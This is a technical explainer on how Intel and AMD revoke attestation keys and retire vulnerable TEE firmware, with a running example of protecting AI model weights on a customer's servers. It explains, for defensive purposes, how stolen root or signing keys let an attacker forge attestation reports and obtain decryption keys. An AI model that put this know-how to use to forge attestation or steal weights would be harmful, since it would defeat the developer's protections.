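# Revoking attestation keys and restoring trust after trusted-hardware vulnerabilities

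## How a chip proves what it runs, and what revocation can change

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it runs. The computer signs with a private key stored inside it, and the chip vendor issues certificates to show that the key belongs to genuine hardware. A bank might demand this evidence before its servers transact with another system, and an AI developer might demand it before sending the decryption key for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

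The evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip and its firmware, the low-level software that comes with the hardware. Researchers keep finding flaws in both. The vendor then has to stop vouching for the flawed firmware versions, and sometimes for an individual machine's signing key, and everyone who checks signatures has to learn of the change. Repaired machines also need a way to show that they have been fixed. Intel, AMD and Nvidia handle this differently, but their systems have the same basic parts.

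### What the hardware protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's own operator. On an ordinary server, the administrator can read every program's memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines. A TEE prevents this by encrypting whatever the processor writes to the memory chips, so data is unencrypted only inside the processor package. Anati (2016), *TEE*, the slides from a talk by Intel's Ittai Anati, describes this design in SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's older TEE, which protects part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. In their study of TDX, Cheng and Ozga (2023) explain that its design treats the host platform as untrustworthy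 or even hostile. With its Hopper generation, Nvidia extended the protected area to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in running AI models. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines this extension.

*Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of Nvidia's 2026 guide to running proprietary models on customers' servers, lists the limits of this protection. The protection does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar traces) or bugs in the software inside the confidential VM, and it does not stop the operator from switching the machine off. Physical attacks and side channels matter for revocation because an attacker can use either to extract the secrets on which attestation depends.

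Suppose a developer has trained a valuable model, and a customer wants to run it on the customer's own servers to keep its data in its building. The developer ships the weights encrypted. Because the customer owns the server and has the administrator's password, it could copy the weights if they were ever unencrypted in ordinary memory. The developer therefore gives the decryption key to a key broker, a service that releases it only to a machine whose attestation report passes a policy. The report has to cover both the processor and the GPU, since the weights end up in the memory of both.

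Companies already work this way. Nvidia publishes a complete design for frontier-model vendors who want to deploy on premises, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as users of the technology for proprietary models. The broker can also run on the customer's premises. In the confidential-VM version of Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the key and its release policy into a key-management system there, which adds another administrator the developer has to trust.

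### One attestation, from challenge to key

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the internet standards community's common vocabulary for the parties. The verifier is the software or service that checks an attestation report against certificates, revocation data and a policy. The relying party is whoever acts on the verifier's result. In the example, this is the developer, and the key broker acts on the developer's behalf.

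Before the confidential VM starts, the developer builds the software image it will run, signs the image, and records its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software. The verifier stores these measurements as reference values.

When the customer's server starts the confidential VM, software inside the VM asks the broker for the key. The verifier replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. The attestation report must include the nonce in its signed contents, so an operator cannot save a good report and replay it later from a machine in a worse state.

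On an Intel machine, the VM then requests from the hardware a report of its measurements and security attributes. A small Intel program running inside an SGX enclave on the same server checks that the report came from that server and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. The GPU produces a second report, tied to the same nonce, so that the verifier can also check the chip to which the VM is about to send the weights.

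A valid signature shows only that somebody holds a certain private key. To find out whose key it is, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, each signed with the next one's key, up to a vendor root certificate that the verifier already stores. *Infrastructure Setup*, Intel's guide for operators of TDX servers, lists the remaining checks: that the platform's components are at the required level, that the measurements match, and that the extra data in the report, such as the nonce, is what the verifier expects.

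For these checks the verifier needs collateral, which is vendor-signed data on which certificates, versions and keys are currently acceptable. Intel's collateral includes a list of firmware levels with their security status, the identity of the genuine signing enclave, and certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which list certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. Each piece has an expiry date, which Intel currently sets at 30 days after download. Intel requires production systems to keep a local copy of the collateral instead of fetching it for every check. A verifier may therefore use data that is weeks old and miss any revocation Intel has published since. Verification fails if the data is missing or expired, according to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*.

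Verification often returns one of several statuses. Intel's *Platform TCB* explains that Intel's verification data distinguishes a machine that is "UpToDate" from one that has the latest patches but an unsafe setting ("ConfigurationNeeded") and from one that lacks patches ("OutOfDate"). The relying party decides which statuses are good enough for a set of model weights. If the result satisfies the policy, the broker sends the key through an encrypted channel into the confidential VM, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

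The vendor signs the certificates and collateral, and may also check the evidence. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the attestation service forwards evidence from specialised hardware to outside services, such as Nvidia's own or Intel's. A developer who follows that design depends on the vendor for both the data and its interpretation.

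Even a correct report usually covers only what the hardware measured when the VM started, as the start-up Confidential AI points out in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, so it omits software loaded later. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be much older.

### What the version numbers count

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, microcode and firmware that the TEE's security depends on. Microcode is the layer of firmware that implements some of the processor's instructions. On Intel's platforms the TCB also includes BIOS settings and some platform software. Most of this can change after the chip leaves the factory, but the circuits and the fuses that hold the chip's cryptographic keys cannot. Hardware bugs therefore cannot strictly be repaired, though Anati notes that a microcode update can work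 around many of them.

Each updatable component has a security version number (SVN), which increases when a security fix makes earlier versions unacceptable. A release that only adds a feature can keep the same SVN. The attestation report includes the SVNs, and the verifier compares them with the vendor's list.

If the number in the report were the only safeguard, an attacker who controls an old, flawed version of the firmware, or has taken its signing key, could simply write a higher one. The processor therefore derives its keys from both the SVN and a root secret set in the chip at manufacture. If a flaw affects firmware with SVN 5 and the fix carries SVN 6, a processor with the fix gets new keys. It can still compute the old storage keys, so data from before the update remains readable. The derivation runs only one way, so a processor with SVN 5 cannot compute the SVN 6 keys it would need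 to support a claim to be at version 6. Intel and AMD build on this idea in different ways. Intel uses certificates for its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), while AMD uses a signing key that itself changes with the firmware, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK).

### Two repairs for two kinds of damage

Vendors can respond to a flaw by raising the lowest acceptable firmware version for a whole product line. In Intel's process, called TCB recovery, the company releases the fix, publishes collateral that marks the older level as out of date, and lets remote parties verify which machines have the update. This suits a bug in code that every chip in the line runs. Google's security review of TDX 1.5, for instance, found a flaw that leaked confidential memory of the TDX module, the Intel firmware that isolates confidential VMs from the host. In the running example, a customer who exploited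 such a flaw might read the weights out of a VM that had legitimately passed attestation. Every server with the old module is equally unsafe, but no key has leaked, so installing the new module makes a server sound again.

When a machine's key is stolen, the vendor instead marks that key as compromised, either by adding its certificate to a revocation list or by changing the answer of an online service that verifiers query (OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol). A thief with the attestation key in the example doesn't need a TEE. He can write a report with the right measurements, the latest SVNs and the fresh nonce, sign it, and receive the decryption key in the memory of an ordinary computer. The forged report passes every check in the policy except the one against the revocation list. Even a genuine report from the GPU may not help, because it contains little information about the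 machine that holds the GPU.

If this thief has the root secret, raising the firmware version does not stop him, because he can compute the keys for later versions too. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported such a case, in which Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies read the Root Provisioning Key out of an Intel processor after several years of work, but it considered a practical attack unlikely. Conversely, if the problem is a firmware bug, revoking one server's certificate does nothing about the same bug in the server next to it.

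Some flaws need both repairs. If a firmware bug lets an attacker read the root secret, the vendor must retire the flawed version to prevent further thefts. It must also revoke the machines whose secrets have already been stolen, because an update cannot replace a secret in the fuses.

| What went wrong | What the attacker can do in the example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware bug exposes VM memory; keys are safe | Read the weights on any unpatched server | Raise the lowest acceptable version |
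| Firmware bug exposes keys of that version only | Forge reports for the old version | Raise the lowest acceptable version; the update brings new keys |
| Physical attack extracts one machine's root secret | Forge reports for that machine at any version | Revoke that machine's key |
| Firmware bug exposes the root secret | Forge reports for every robbed machine, even after the update | Both |

The table makes the choice look easier than it is, because the last two rows assume that the vendor knows which machines to name. Every report shows the firmware version, so anyone can identify the machines that raising the version would affect. But a report forged with a stolen key looks like a genuine one, and the vendor can't revoke the key until someone discovers the theft. Elod raised this problem on Intel's user forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, after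 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract a TDX machine's PCK. The attack can take place while the machine is offline, or years before installation if the processor is second-hand, and the thief can use the key much later.

Intel stops assessing a product for vulnerabilities once it passes what Intel calls its End of Servicing Lifetime. From the next TCB recovery onwards, Intel's collateral no longer allows any positive attestation result for that product. The machines may work as before, but a developer whose policy requires an up-to-date status will stop sending them keys.

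### Who has to act

A chip vendor's fix reaches the relying party only after several other organisations have acted. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, which tracks the company's recoveries, shows how the route varies. The February 2026 recovery addressed out-of-bounds reads and writes in the TDX module. Operators could install the new module on a running server if the hypervisor supported this, and otherwise had to restart. For the August 2025 recovery, operators of TDX machines needed a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, from the company that made the board or server. Intel first had to deliver its components to that company. If a board maker is slow or has lost interest in an older model, the operator may have no way to complete the recovery.

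The operator then installs the update and reboots. If the fix touched a component inside the BIOS, the operator also has to register the platform with Intel again and fetch new PCK certificates, or the platform's reports will not reflect the new level. The verifier needs new collateral to recognise that level and downgrade the old one. A firmware or driver update also changes the evidence, so Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the relying party, here the developer, to set new reference values before its broker resumes releasing keys in production. If the developer forgets, the broker may refuse keys to customers who patched promptly.

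Because of this coordination, vendors do not mark every machine "out of date" on the day of disclosure. Intel says an immediate change could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users, so it allows grace periods during which a verifier can keep treating an unpatched machine as current.

A server can be protected against a flaw before its attestation shows it. An operating system can load new microcode into a running processor, and the fix may take effect at once. For some flaws, however, Intel's attestation reflects the fix only if the BIOS loaded the microcode at startup, so the server's report shows the old level until the new BIOS is in place. The mismatch can also result from a vendor's mistake. During the recovery that began in May 2025, Intel found that its collateral required a BIOS update on some processors for which microcode loaded by the operating system should have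 been enough. Intel corrected the collateral and told infrastructure providers to obtain new certificates for their platforms.

A patch that does not show up in the report still helps the customer by keeping out other attackers, but it gives the developer no assurance. The developer cannot inspect the server and sees the same report from a patched machine as from an unpatched one. Nor can the developer take the customer's word, because the TEE is supposed to protect the weights from the customer. A customer who wanted to steal them would have good reason to keep the flawed firmware and claim to have patched it. The attestable version is the only part of the repair that does not depend on the customer's honesty.

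### What revocation cannot take back

Revocation takes effect only when a verifier checks a report. Suppose the broker released the key to the customer's server in March and Intel marked the server's firmware as out of date in May. The confidential VM that started in March still has the key and the decrypted weights in its memory, and Intel's announcement doesn't remove them. The broker can refuse the next request, for example when the VM restarts. If someone used the flaw in April to copy the key or the weights, the refusal comes too late, and the copy works on any computer.

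Checking more often shortens the interval but doesn't eliminate it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state, or the policy for judging it, can change immediately after the machine produces its evidence. They also describe an arrangement in which the machine keeps the verifier's favourable answer and presents it to several relying parties, like a passport. An answer from before the revocation can then remain in use until it expires or the relying party asks for a new one. A flaw also exists before anyone publishes it, and every report the broker accepted in that period was valid under the rules at the time. The developer can learn from the broker's release log which machines received the key, but not whether anybody exploited them.

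Changing keys regularly limits this kind of loss for some data. Crews (2022) calls this property "bounded lookback" in *A Formal Foundation for Recoverability*, and built a prototype that adds key rotation to EnclaveDB, a database that runs inside SGX. A thief who obtains one key can then read only part of the database's history. Key rotation protects model weights much less, because they are one large file that doesn't change. Even if the developer re-encrypts them under a new key, a customer who kept the old file and stole the old key can still decrypt the whole model. A new key does protect a model that the developer has not yet shipped, as long as the broker no longer releases keys to the compromised machine.

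## How Intel retires vulnerable firmware through versioned certificates

Intel ties a machine's signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), to the security version numbers (SVNs) of its firmware, and publishes a signed list of the SVNs it accepts, called TCB Info. Tying the key to the SVNs makes it hard for a machine to claim newer firmware than it runs. By updating the list, Intel can lower the status of a previously accepted version without changing anything on the machine. SGX and TDX both work this way, and TDX adds a check on its own firmware module.

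### From the fuses to the quote

According to heise online, which draws on older SGX documentation, every SGX-capable processor leaves the factory with two root secrets in its fuses. Intel generates a separate Root Provisioning Key for each chip and keeps a copy in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, in a protected data centre. The Root Sealing Key also differs from chip to chip, but Intel keeps no copy. Software uses keys derived from it to encrypt data that only the same machine should be able to decrypt.

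The PCK is derived from the Root Provisioning Key. In its certificate specification, Intel (2020) describes the PCK as unique to one processor or multiprocessor server, and to that machine's TCB. On the machine, only the Provisioning Certification Enclave can compute the key. This enclave is a small Intel program that SGX protects from the rest of the system.

An Intel program called the quoting enclave signs quotes with an attestation key that it creates for the purpose, not with the PCK. The certification enclave then uses the PCK to sign a statement that this attestation key originated on genuine hardware. The verifier's chain of certificates leads from the PCK to an Intel root certificate that is valid until the end of 2049. PCK certificates last about seven years, and a server can go through many recoveries in that time, so expiry plays almost no part in retiring firmware.

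Intel can certify a PCK because it can compute the key's public half. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a privacy software platform, explains that Intel knows each chip's Root Provisioning Key for this purpose. To get a certificate, the operator of a single-processor machine sends Intel's provisioning service the chip's encrypted identifier and its SVNs. The operator can also request certificates for all of the chip's TCB levels at once.

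Servers with several processors generate joint root keys that Intel does not know in advance. The server exports these keys in a file called the platform manifest, which the operator sends to Intel. According to the service's documentation, Intel stores the keys if the operator registers the platform directly. If the operator instead sends the manifest with the first certificate request, Intel derives the PCK and immediately discards the root keys. A flag in the certificate shows whether Intel stored the keys. Discarding them means Intel has fewer secrets that could leak, but the operator must also supply a manifest with later requests.

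### Why old firmware cannot claim the new level

A machine with old firmware can easily get the certificate for a newer TCB level, because certificates are public and Intel's service provides them for every level. But the machine doesn't have the matching private key.

The one-way derivation that Anati describes prevents older firmware from computing the keys of newer versions. In a simplified form of the scheme, the key for version 5 is K5 = H(K6), where K6 is the key for version 6 and H is a hash function that nobody can invert. At start-up, the hardware begins with a secret for the highest version the scheme allows, applies H once for each step down to the version of the firmware it has loaded, and gives the firmware only the final result. Firmware at version 6 can therefore compute K5, but firmware at version 5 would have to invert H to find K6.

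A real processor tracks the versions of many components and packs them into a 128-bit value. Two such values can't be compared like ordinary numbers, because a machine may be ahead in one component and behind in another. Intel's certificate therefore also lists sixteen component SVNs separately, along with the SVN of the certification enclave.

The scheme works only if flawed firmware never has access to a secret from higher up the chain. A stolen K5 is no longer useful once Intel retires version 5, but an attacker who steals the hardware's starting secret can derive K6 and every key above it.

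The TDX module is an exception because its SVN is in the attestation report rather than the PCK certificate, so replacing the module does not change the PCK. If the module wrote its own SVN, an old module could in principle report a newer one. The layer beneath the module should prevent this. The certificate includes the SVNs of the microcode and the loader that installs the module, so a false module SVN would also require a flaw in one of those components.

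### How a verifier reads TCB Info

The verifier uses the processor model code in the PCK certificate to fetch the right TCB Info. This file has an issue date, a date for the next update, and a sequence number that rises with each recovery. Its main part is a list of TCB levels, newest first. Each level sets a minimum SVN for every component and assigns a status to machines that meet those minimums. It may also name the security advisories that explain the status.

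The verifier checks the levels from the top of the list and takes the status of the first one the machine matches. A machine matches a level only if every one of its SVNs is at least as high as the minimum that level sets for it. If no level matches, the machine's level is unsupported.

Suppose the TCB Info for a server model looks like this. The numbers are invented, and the other components play no role.

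| BIOS-loaded microcode | Microcode loaded by the operating system | Certification enclave | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13 | UpToDate |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | OutOfDate |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Revoked |

Suppose a server presents a certificate with the numbers 3, 5 and 13. Its BIOS-loaded microcode is at 3, below the UpToDate minimum of 4, and the 5 in the next column does not compensate for that. The server meets every minimum for the OutOfDate level, so its status is OutOfDate. If the operator installs a BIOS with microcode 4 and fetches the matching certificate, the server becomes UpToDate.

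On a TDX machine, the verifier then checks the TDX module. The main list covered the first TDX modules, but Intel publishes a separate list of module SVNs for later generations. If that list marks SVN 7 as UpToDate and SVN 5 as OutOfDate, a server's module at SVN 6 is OutOfDate, even though the rest of the platform has just become UpToDate. A developer who checks only the platform result would miss this. Intel publishes a third list for the quoting enclave, along with the identity of its signer, so that an operator cannot substitute its own quoting program.

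Intel defines seven statuses for the platform. The module and the quoting enclave can only be UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked.

| Status | Meaning | Who can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that Intel currently enforces | – |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Firmware is current, but the protected software may need defences of its own | Whoever writes that software |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Firmware is current, but a platform setting may be unsafe | The operator |
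| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these apply | Both |
| OutOfDate | An enforced fix is missing | The operator, by updating |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | A fix is missing and a setting may be unsafe | The operator |
| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy | The operator, if the machine can reach a higher level |

Intel considers a fix enforced when attestation can detect whether it is present and gives a different result if it is missing. An UpToDate machine may therefore lack a published fix, either because attestation cannot detect it or because Intel does not enforce it yet. The enforcement date also depends on which edition of the collateral the verifier requests.

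A relying party can choose to accept a machine whose status is OutOfDate. Intel gives the example of a machine that lacks only fixes for very minor flaws. Such a policy depends on the list of advisories, which has been unreliable. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes an error in Intel's verification library that could leave out advisories for the TDX module. The error appeared with the autumn 2024 recovery and persisted into the August 2025 one, until Intel fixed it in a release late that year. The status stayed correct, but a developer who accepted OutOfDate machines unless a particular advisory was listed might have sent keys to servers with the flaw it described.

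### From a fix to a fix that shows

The invented table also illustrates a recovery. Before the flaw is discovered, the level that requires microcode SVN 3 is at the top of the list with status UpToDate. Intel writes a fix and gives the new microcode SVN 4. On the day of disclosure, it adds the level that requires SVN 4, changes the old level's status to OutOfDate, raises the sequence number, and starts issuing PCK certificates for the new level.

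After the operator installs the microcode and restarts the server, the processor derives a new PCK, and the operator needs a new certificate for it. A multi-processor server must first send Intel an updated manifest. Until it does, Intel's service reports that the certificate for the new level is not available. Once the certificate arrives, the certification enclave certifies the attestation key with the new PCK, and the next quote includes the new version numbers.

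In its guidance on grace periods, Intel puts the microcode or software update first, the new PCK certificates second, and the new collateral last. If the developer's verifier gets the new collateral early, it will reject servers that have the fix but not their new certificates, because it reads the platform's SVNs from the certificate. A system can also stay out of date after the operator has applied the recovery procedure. For this case, Intel's *Encountered Error*, a support note last reviewed in 2023, recommends installing the newest BIOS and resetting SGX to its factory state, which makes the platform set up its keys again.

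### BIOS, microcode and module updates

How much a recovery disrupts a data centre depends on which component the fix changes. Intel's table of affected processors lists how the fix for each flaw is delivered on each processor.

| What changes | How the fix arrives | What has to stop before attestation shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode that attestation recognises only from the BIOS | New BIOS from the server or board maker | The whole server, for a restart |
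| Authenticated code module, a signed Intel program that runs at start-up | New BIOS | The whole server, for a cold reset |
| Microcode for SGX | The operating system loads it | All SGX enclaves; without operating-system support, the server needs a warm reset |
| Microcode for TDX | The operating system loads it | Nothing, if the hypervisor supports updates that preserve confidential VMs; otherwise a warm reset |
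| TDX module | The hypervisor loads it | The same as for TDX microcode |
| One of Intel's own SGX enclaves | Software update | Only that enclave |

A warm reset restarts the server without cutting power, while a cold reset also cuts the power. Either one ends every VM on the machine.

For SGX, the operator can avoid a reset by shutting down all enclaves and running a processor instruction called EUPDATESVN, which makes the processor adopt the new SVN. No enclave that ran on the flawed microcode is then still running under the new SVN. A TDX update that preserves confidential VMs is less disruptive, but those VMs were running before the flaw was fixed, so a developer who suspects that someone exploited it still has reason to restart them.

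One recovery can involve several of these routes, and the operator's workload depends on the most disruptive one. In Intel's May 2025 recovery, TCB-R 19, Xeon 6 processors with E-cores (the smaller, more efficient kind) needed microcode from the operating system for one flaw, microcode in the BIOS for another, and a new authenticated code module for a third. The new module required a new BIOS and a cold reset for every such server. In August 2025, TCB-R 20 required both a new TDX module and BIOS microcode for 5th-generation Xeon servers, so swapping the module on a running machine was not enough.

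Intel's own data can also require a more demanding fix than the flaw needs. The May 2025 collateral error did this for Indirect Target Selection, a branch-prediction flaw that operators could have fixed on a running SGX system by shutting down the enclaves. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel attributed the error to "an implementation oversight".

### TCB-R 21 and the flaws of August 2026

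TCB-R 21, which began on February 10, 2026, changed only the TDX module, so operators of servers that support SGX but not TDX did not need to do anything.

A planned review found most of its flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes this review of TDX, which Google and Intel carried out in the second and third quarters of 2025. The reviewers concentrated on two features Intel had added since the first version of the module: moving a running confidential VM to another server, and dividing one confidential VM into partitions.

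In the main advisory, INTEL-SA-01397, Intel (2026) lists six flaws and credits Google's team with finding five. The most serious is a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations. It scores 8.4 out of 10 and could let an attacker who controls the hypervisor read and alter protected data. The other five score 5.6. These scores probably understate the danger to a model developer. The formula gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs administrator rights, since an administrator can already read everything on an ordinary server. In the running example, the customer has those rights from the start.

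The flaws affected modules up to version 1.5.20 on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.12 on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores. In its recovery table, Intel calls for versions 1.5.24 and 2.0.14 respectively. A verifier compares the module's SVN, not its release number. The two need not change together, so the developer relies on Intel to have raised the SVN with the right release.

Six months later, on August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed in INTEL-SA-01436 three more flaws that its own employees had found in the TDX module. The worst is an authentication error with a score of 7.0 that may expose protected data or let an attacker alter it. The flaws affect versions up to 1.5.28 on the older Xeons and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, so any of those servers that had installed only what TCB-R 21 required were still vulnerable. Intel does not list Xeon 6 processors with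 E-cores, which TCB-R 21 also covered, as affected.

Intel mentions no TCB recovery in this advisory. In June 2026, before the disclosure, the last entry in its recovery table was TCB-R 21, and the number and date of any recovery for these flaws remain unclear. Intel may still plan one. It also mentioned no recovery in INTEL-SA-01397, but TCB-R 21 covered that advisory from the day of disclosure. Until a TCB level requires the newer module, a developer cannot use the status to identify which servers have it.

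Two other advisories of the same day concern the microcode of Xeon 6 processors with TDX. In INTEL-SA-01404, Intel (2026) announces a planned recovery, without a number or date, for an information leak that scores only 4.3. In INTEL-SA-01379, Intel (2026) mentions no recovery for an error, scored 7.0, in handling overlapping protected memory ranges. Intel had earlier promised a recovery without details for INTEL-SA-01311, a memory-overlap flaw in Xeon 6 processors, and its table now lists that flaw under TCB-R 20.

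Operators have to combine all this information themselves. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), a notice from a company that runs Ethereum infrastructure on TDX servers, lists four disclosures as relevant to its systems, but not INTEL-SA-01436. Flashbots reported that it had already dealt with two of the four by installing module 1.5.25 and new microcode. If its servers use 4th- or 5th-generation Xeons, INTEL-SA-01436 covers that module version. The other two disclosures concerned Intel's software for confidential VMs and Intel's verification library, neither of which Flashbots uses. The developer has to fix a flaw in the verification library, and the SVNs in a server's report don't show whether the developer has done so.

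### A root key read from a Celeron

This depends on the root secrets staying inside the chip. In 2024, Mark Ermolov announced on X that he had read an Intel processor's Root Provisioning Key, and he described the Root Sealing Key as compromised too. He had spent about seven years getting into protected areas of Intel's chips, and during that time had found a way into a debugging mode that Intel reserves for hardware developers under contract.

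Intel played down the result, and heise online found Intel's arguments understandable. The chip was a low-cost Celeron from the Gemini Lake family, which Intel had discontinued years before. Ermolov had physical access to it and used several vulnerabilities that Intel said had had patches available since 2017. Intel concluded that the attack had no bearing on current servers.

That answer is reasonable for this particular attack, but its point about patches is weak because patches protect a chip only if the owner installs them. An owner who wants the root key can keep the old firmware, extract the key, and then also compute the PCK for the patched level, unless the hardware prevents the old firmware from running. A report forged this way would show a fully updated machine, and Intel would have to revoke the chip's own certificates to stop the attacker.

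Sources disagree about which root keys a thief would need. According to heise online, the PCK comes from both root keys, while Sharemind says it comes from the Root Provisioning Key alone. Sharemind's account fits Intel's provisioning service better, at least for single-processor machines, because Intel can certify those machines' PCKs without receiving any key from them, even though it keeps no copy of the Root Sealing Key. If Sharemind is right, the Root Provisioning Key would be enough to forge attestation, and the Root Sealing Key would matter for data that software had encrypted on the machine the key came from.

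Other parts of the scheme limit the damage. Each chip has its own root keys, so Ermolov's success with one Celeron did not expose the keys of any other chip. The certificate also states the processor model, which a thief cannot change because Intel signs the certificate. Gemini Lake chips do not support TDX, so a developer who requires a TDX report from a Xeon would reject anything signed with the Celeron's key. A relying party that accepts SGX reports from any genuine Intel chip has less protection. A theft from Intel's own store of root keys would be far worse because it could affect many chips.

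In June 2026, Intel's recovery table still listed Gemini Lake among the supported processors with SGX. Once Intel stops servicing the family, none of its chips will get positive attestation results after the next recovery. This will also disable any stolen Gemini Lake keys that nobody has reported.

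## How AMD ties its signing key to the firmware version, and how this failed on Milan

On an AMD server, the AMD Secure Processor, a small second processor inside the chip, signs the attestation reports. It runs its own firmware, which AMD supplies and signs, and keeps its keys inaccessible to the hypervisor. With SEV-SNP, it signs reports with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which changes with the firmware version.

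AMD has no equivalent of Intel's TCB Info, a signed list of acceptable versions, so the relying party has to set the minimum versions itself. The design also depends on one secret in each chip's fuses. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret from Milan processors using only software. Milan was the first AMD server generation with SEV-SNP. It came after Naples and Rome, and was followed by Genoa and Turin.

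### One key for the life of the chip

AMD introduced the first version of SEV in 2016. Every chip had a single Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which the Secure Processor derived from a secret in the chip's fuses and used to authenticate the machine. The key did not depend on the firmware and remained valid for the life of the chip.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the CEK from three Naples processors through a flaw in the Secure Processor's firmware that AMD had already fixed. The fix did not protect the key, because the chip accepted any firmware that AMD had signed, including old versions. An attacker could reinstall the flawed version, extract the key, and then return to the newest version. With the key, the attacker could claim any version the relying party required. SEV let a VM's owner set a minimum version, but only the firmware enforced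 it, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could ignore it.

One stolen key was also enough to attack other machines. SEV lets operators move a running VM to another server. The first server encrypts the VM's memory so that only a genuine AMD machine can read it. An attacker who had stolen any chip's CEK could pose as the receiving machine and decrypt the memory, even if the first server had no flaw. The VM's owner could prevent this by forbidding migration, but would then lose a feature that cloud customers rely on when a server fails or is overloaded.

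AMD told the researchers that it could stop chips from loading the flawed firmware by replacing the key that authenticates firmware. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had replaced the key. Replacing it would not have solved the problem anyway, because any CEK an attacker had already stolen would have stayed valid.

Buhren and colleagues therefore proposed deriving the signing key from both the fuse secret and the firmware versions. The chip would combine the secret with the version of the first piece of firmware, pass on only the result, and combine that with the version of the next piece. A key stolen from flawed firmware would then not match the certificate for the repaired version.

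### The hash chain

AMD built a similar idea into SEV-SNP, with a one-way hash chain like Intel's. Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, reconstructed the method from the firmware. Each layer of firmware has a security version number (SVN) between 0 and 255. The chain runs down from a secret seed for version 255:

seed(i − 1) = SHA-384(seed(i))

The chip derives the seed for version v by applying SHA-384, a standard hash function, 255 − v times. Version 24 therefore takes 231 hashes, and an update to version 25 reduces this to 230.

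A short example, worked by hand, shows who can compute which values in the chain. Suppose versions run from 0 to 4, the root secret is 37, and the "hash" squares a number and keeps the last two digits.

| Version | Seed | How the chip gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 | The root secret |
| 3 | 69 | 37² = 1369 |
| 2 | 61 | 69² = 4761 |
| 1 | 21 | 61² = 3721 |
| 0 | 41 | 21² = 441 |

Suppose a server runs version 2, and a flaw lets an attacker read its seed, 61. The square of 61 ends in 21, which is the seed for version 1, so he can also sign as version 1. AMD then releases version 3, and the relying party stops accepting anything lower. To sign as version 3, the attacker needs the chip's new seed, a number whose square ends in 61. Four two-digit numbers fit (19, 31, 69 and 81), and he can't tell from 61 which one the chip uses. With two digits he could try all four, but a SHA-384 value has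 384 bits, far too many to search.

An attacker who learns the root secret, 37, can compute the seed for every version. Squaring 37 once gives the seed for version 3, and further squarings give the seeds for earlier versions. If AMD releases version 4, the highest version, the attacker already has its seed, because that seed is the root secret itself.

On Milan, three layers of firmware matter: the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware that runs after it, and the main processor's microcode. The chip runs a chain for each of them in that order. When the bootloader's chain has reached the right version, the chip puts eight zero bytes in front of the seed and hashes it once more:

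start of the next chain = SHA-384(eight zero bytes ‖ seed(v))

The sign ‖ means concatenation. The result is the version-255 seed for the next chain. Without the zeros, this seed would equal the bootloader's seed for version v − 1, so different combinations of versions would share a key. The SEV firmware's chain seeds the microcode's chain in the same way, and the Secure Processor turns the final result into the private key that signs reports.

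Only the boot ROM, which is fixed in the silicon and runs first, is supposed to handle the root secret. It reads the bootloader's version from an AMD-signed header, computes the seeds, and blocks further reads of the secret fuses until the chip loses power. Shen and Qin confirmed that this block works.

The chip also gives the firmware the seeds for lower versions, so an operator can have new firmware sign as an older version. AMD permits this for compatibility, and a developer may therefore see an old version number on a server that has the fix. The firmware will not report a version higher than its own.

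Because the bootloader's chain comes before the SEV firmware's, an attacker who controls an old bootloader has the starting seed for the SEV firmware's chain. He can then compute a valid key for any version of the SEV firmware and microcode, even versions that do not exist yet. Buhren and colleagues did not consider this a vulnerability, since the key remains tied to the bootloader's old version number. That protects the developer only if the verifier also checks the bootloader's version. If the broker sets a minimum version only for the SEV firmware, it will release the decryption key to this attacker.

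### Certificates that AMD makes on request

To check a report, the verifier needs a certificate for that chip at those versions. It sends the chip's identifier and the version numbers to AMD's key distribution service, which creates the certificate on request. The certificate is valid for seven years, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). An intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, signs it, and the AMD Root Key signs the intermediate key's certificate. Both keys are specific to one processor line, such as Milan. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* notes that the service's interface has no methods for enumeration, so nobody outside AMD can use it to list the chips it covers.

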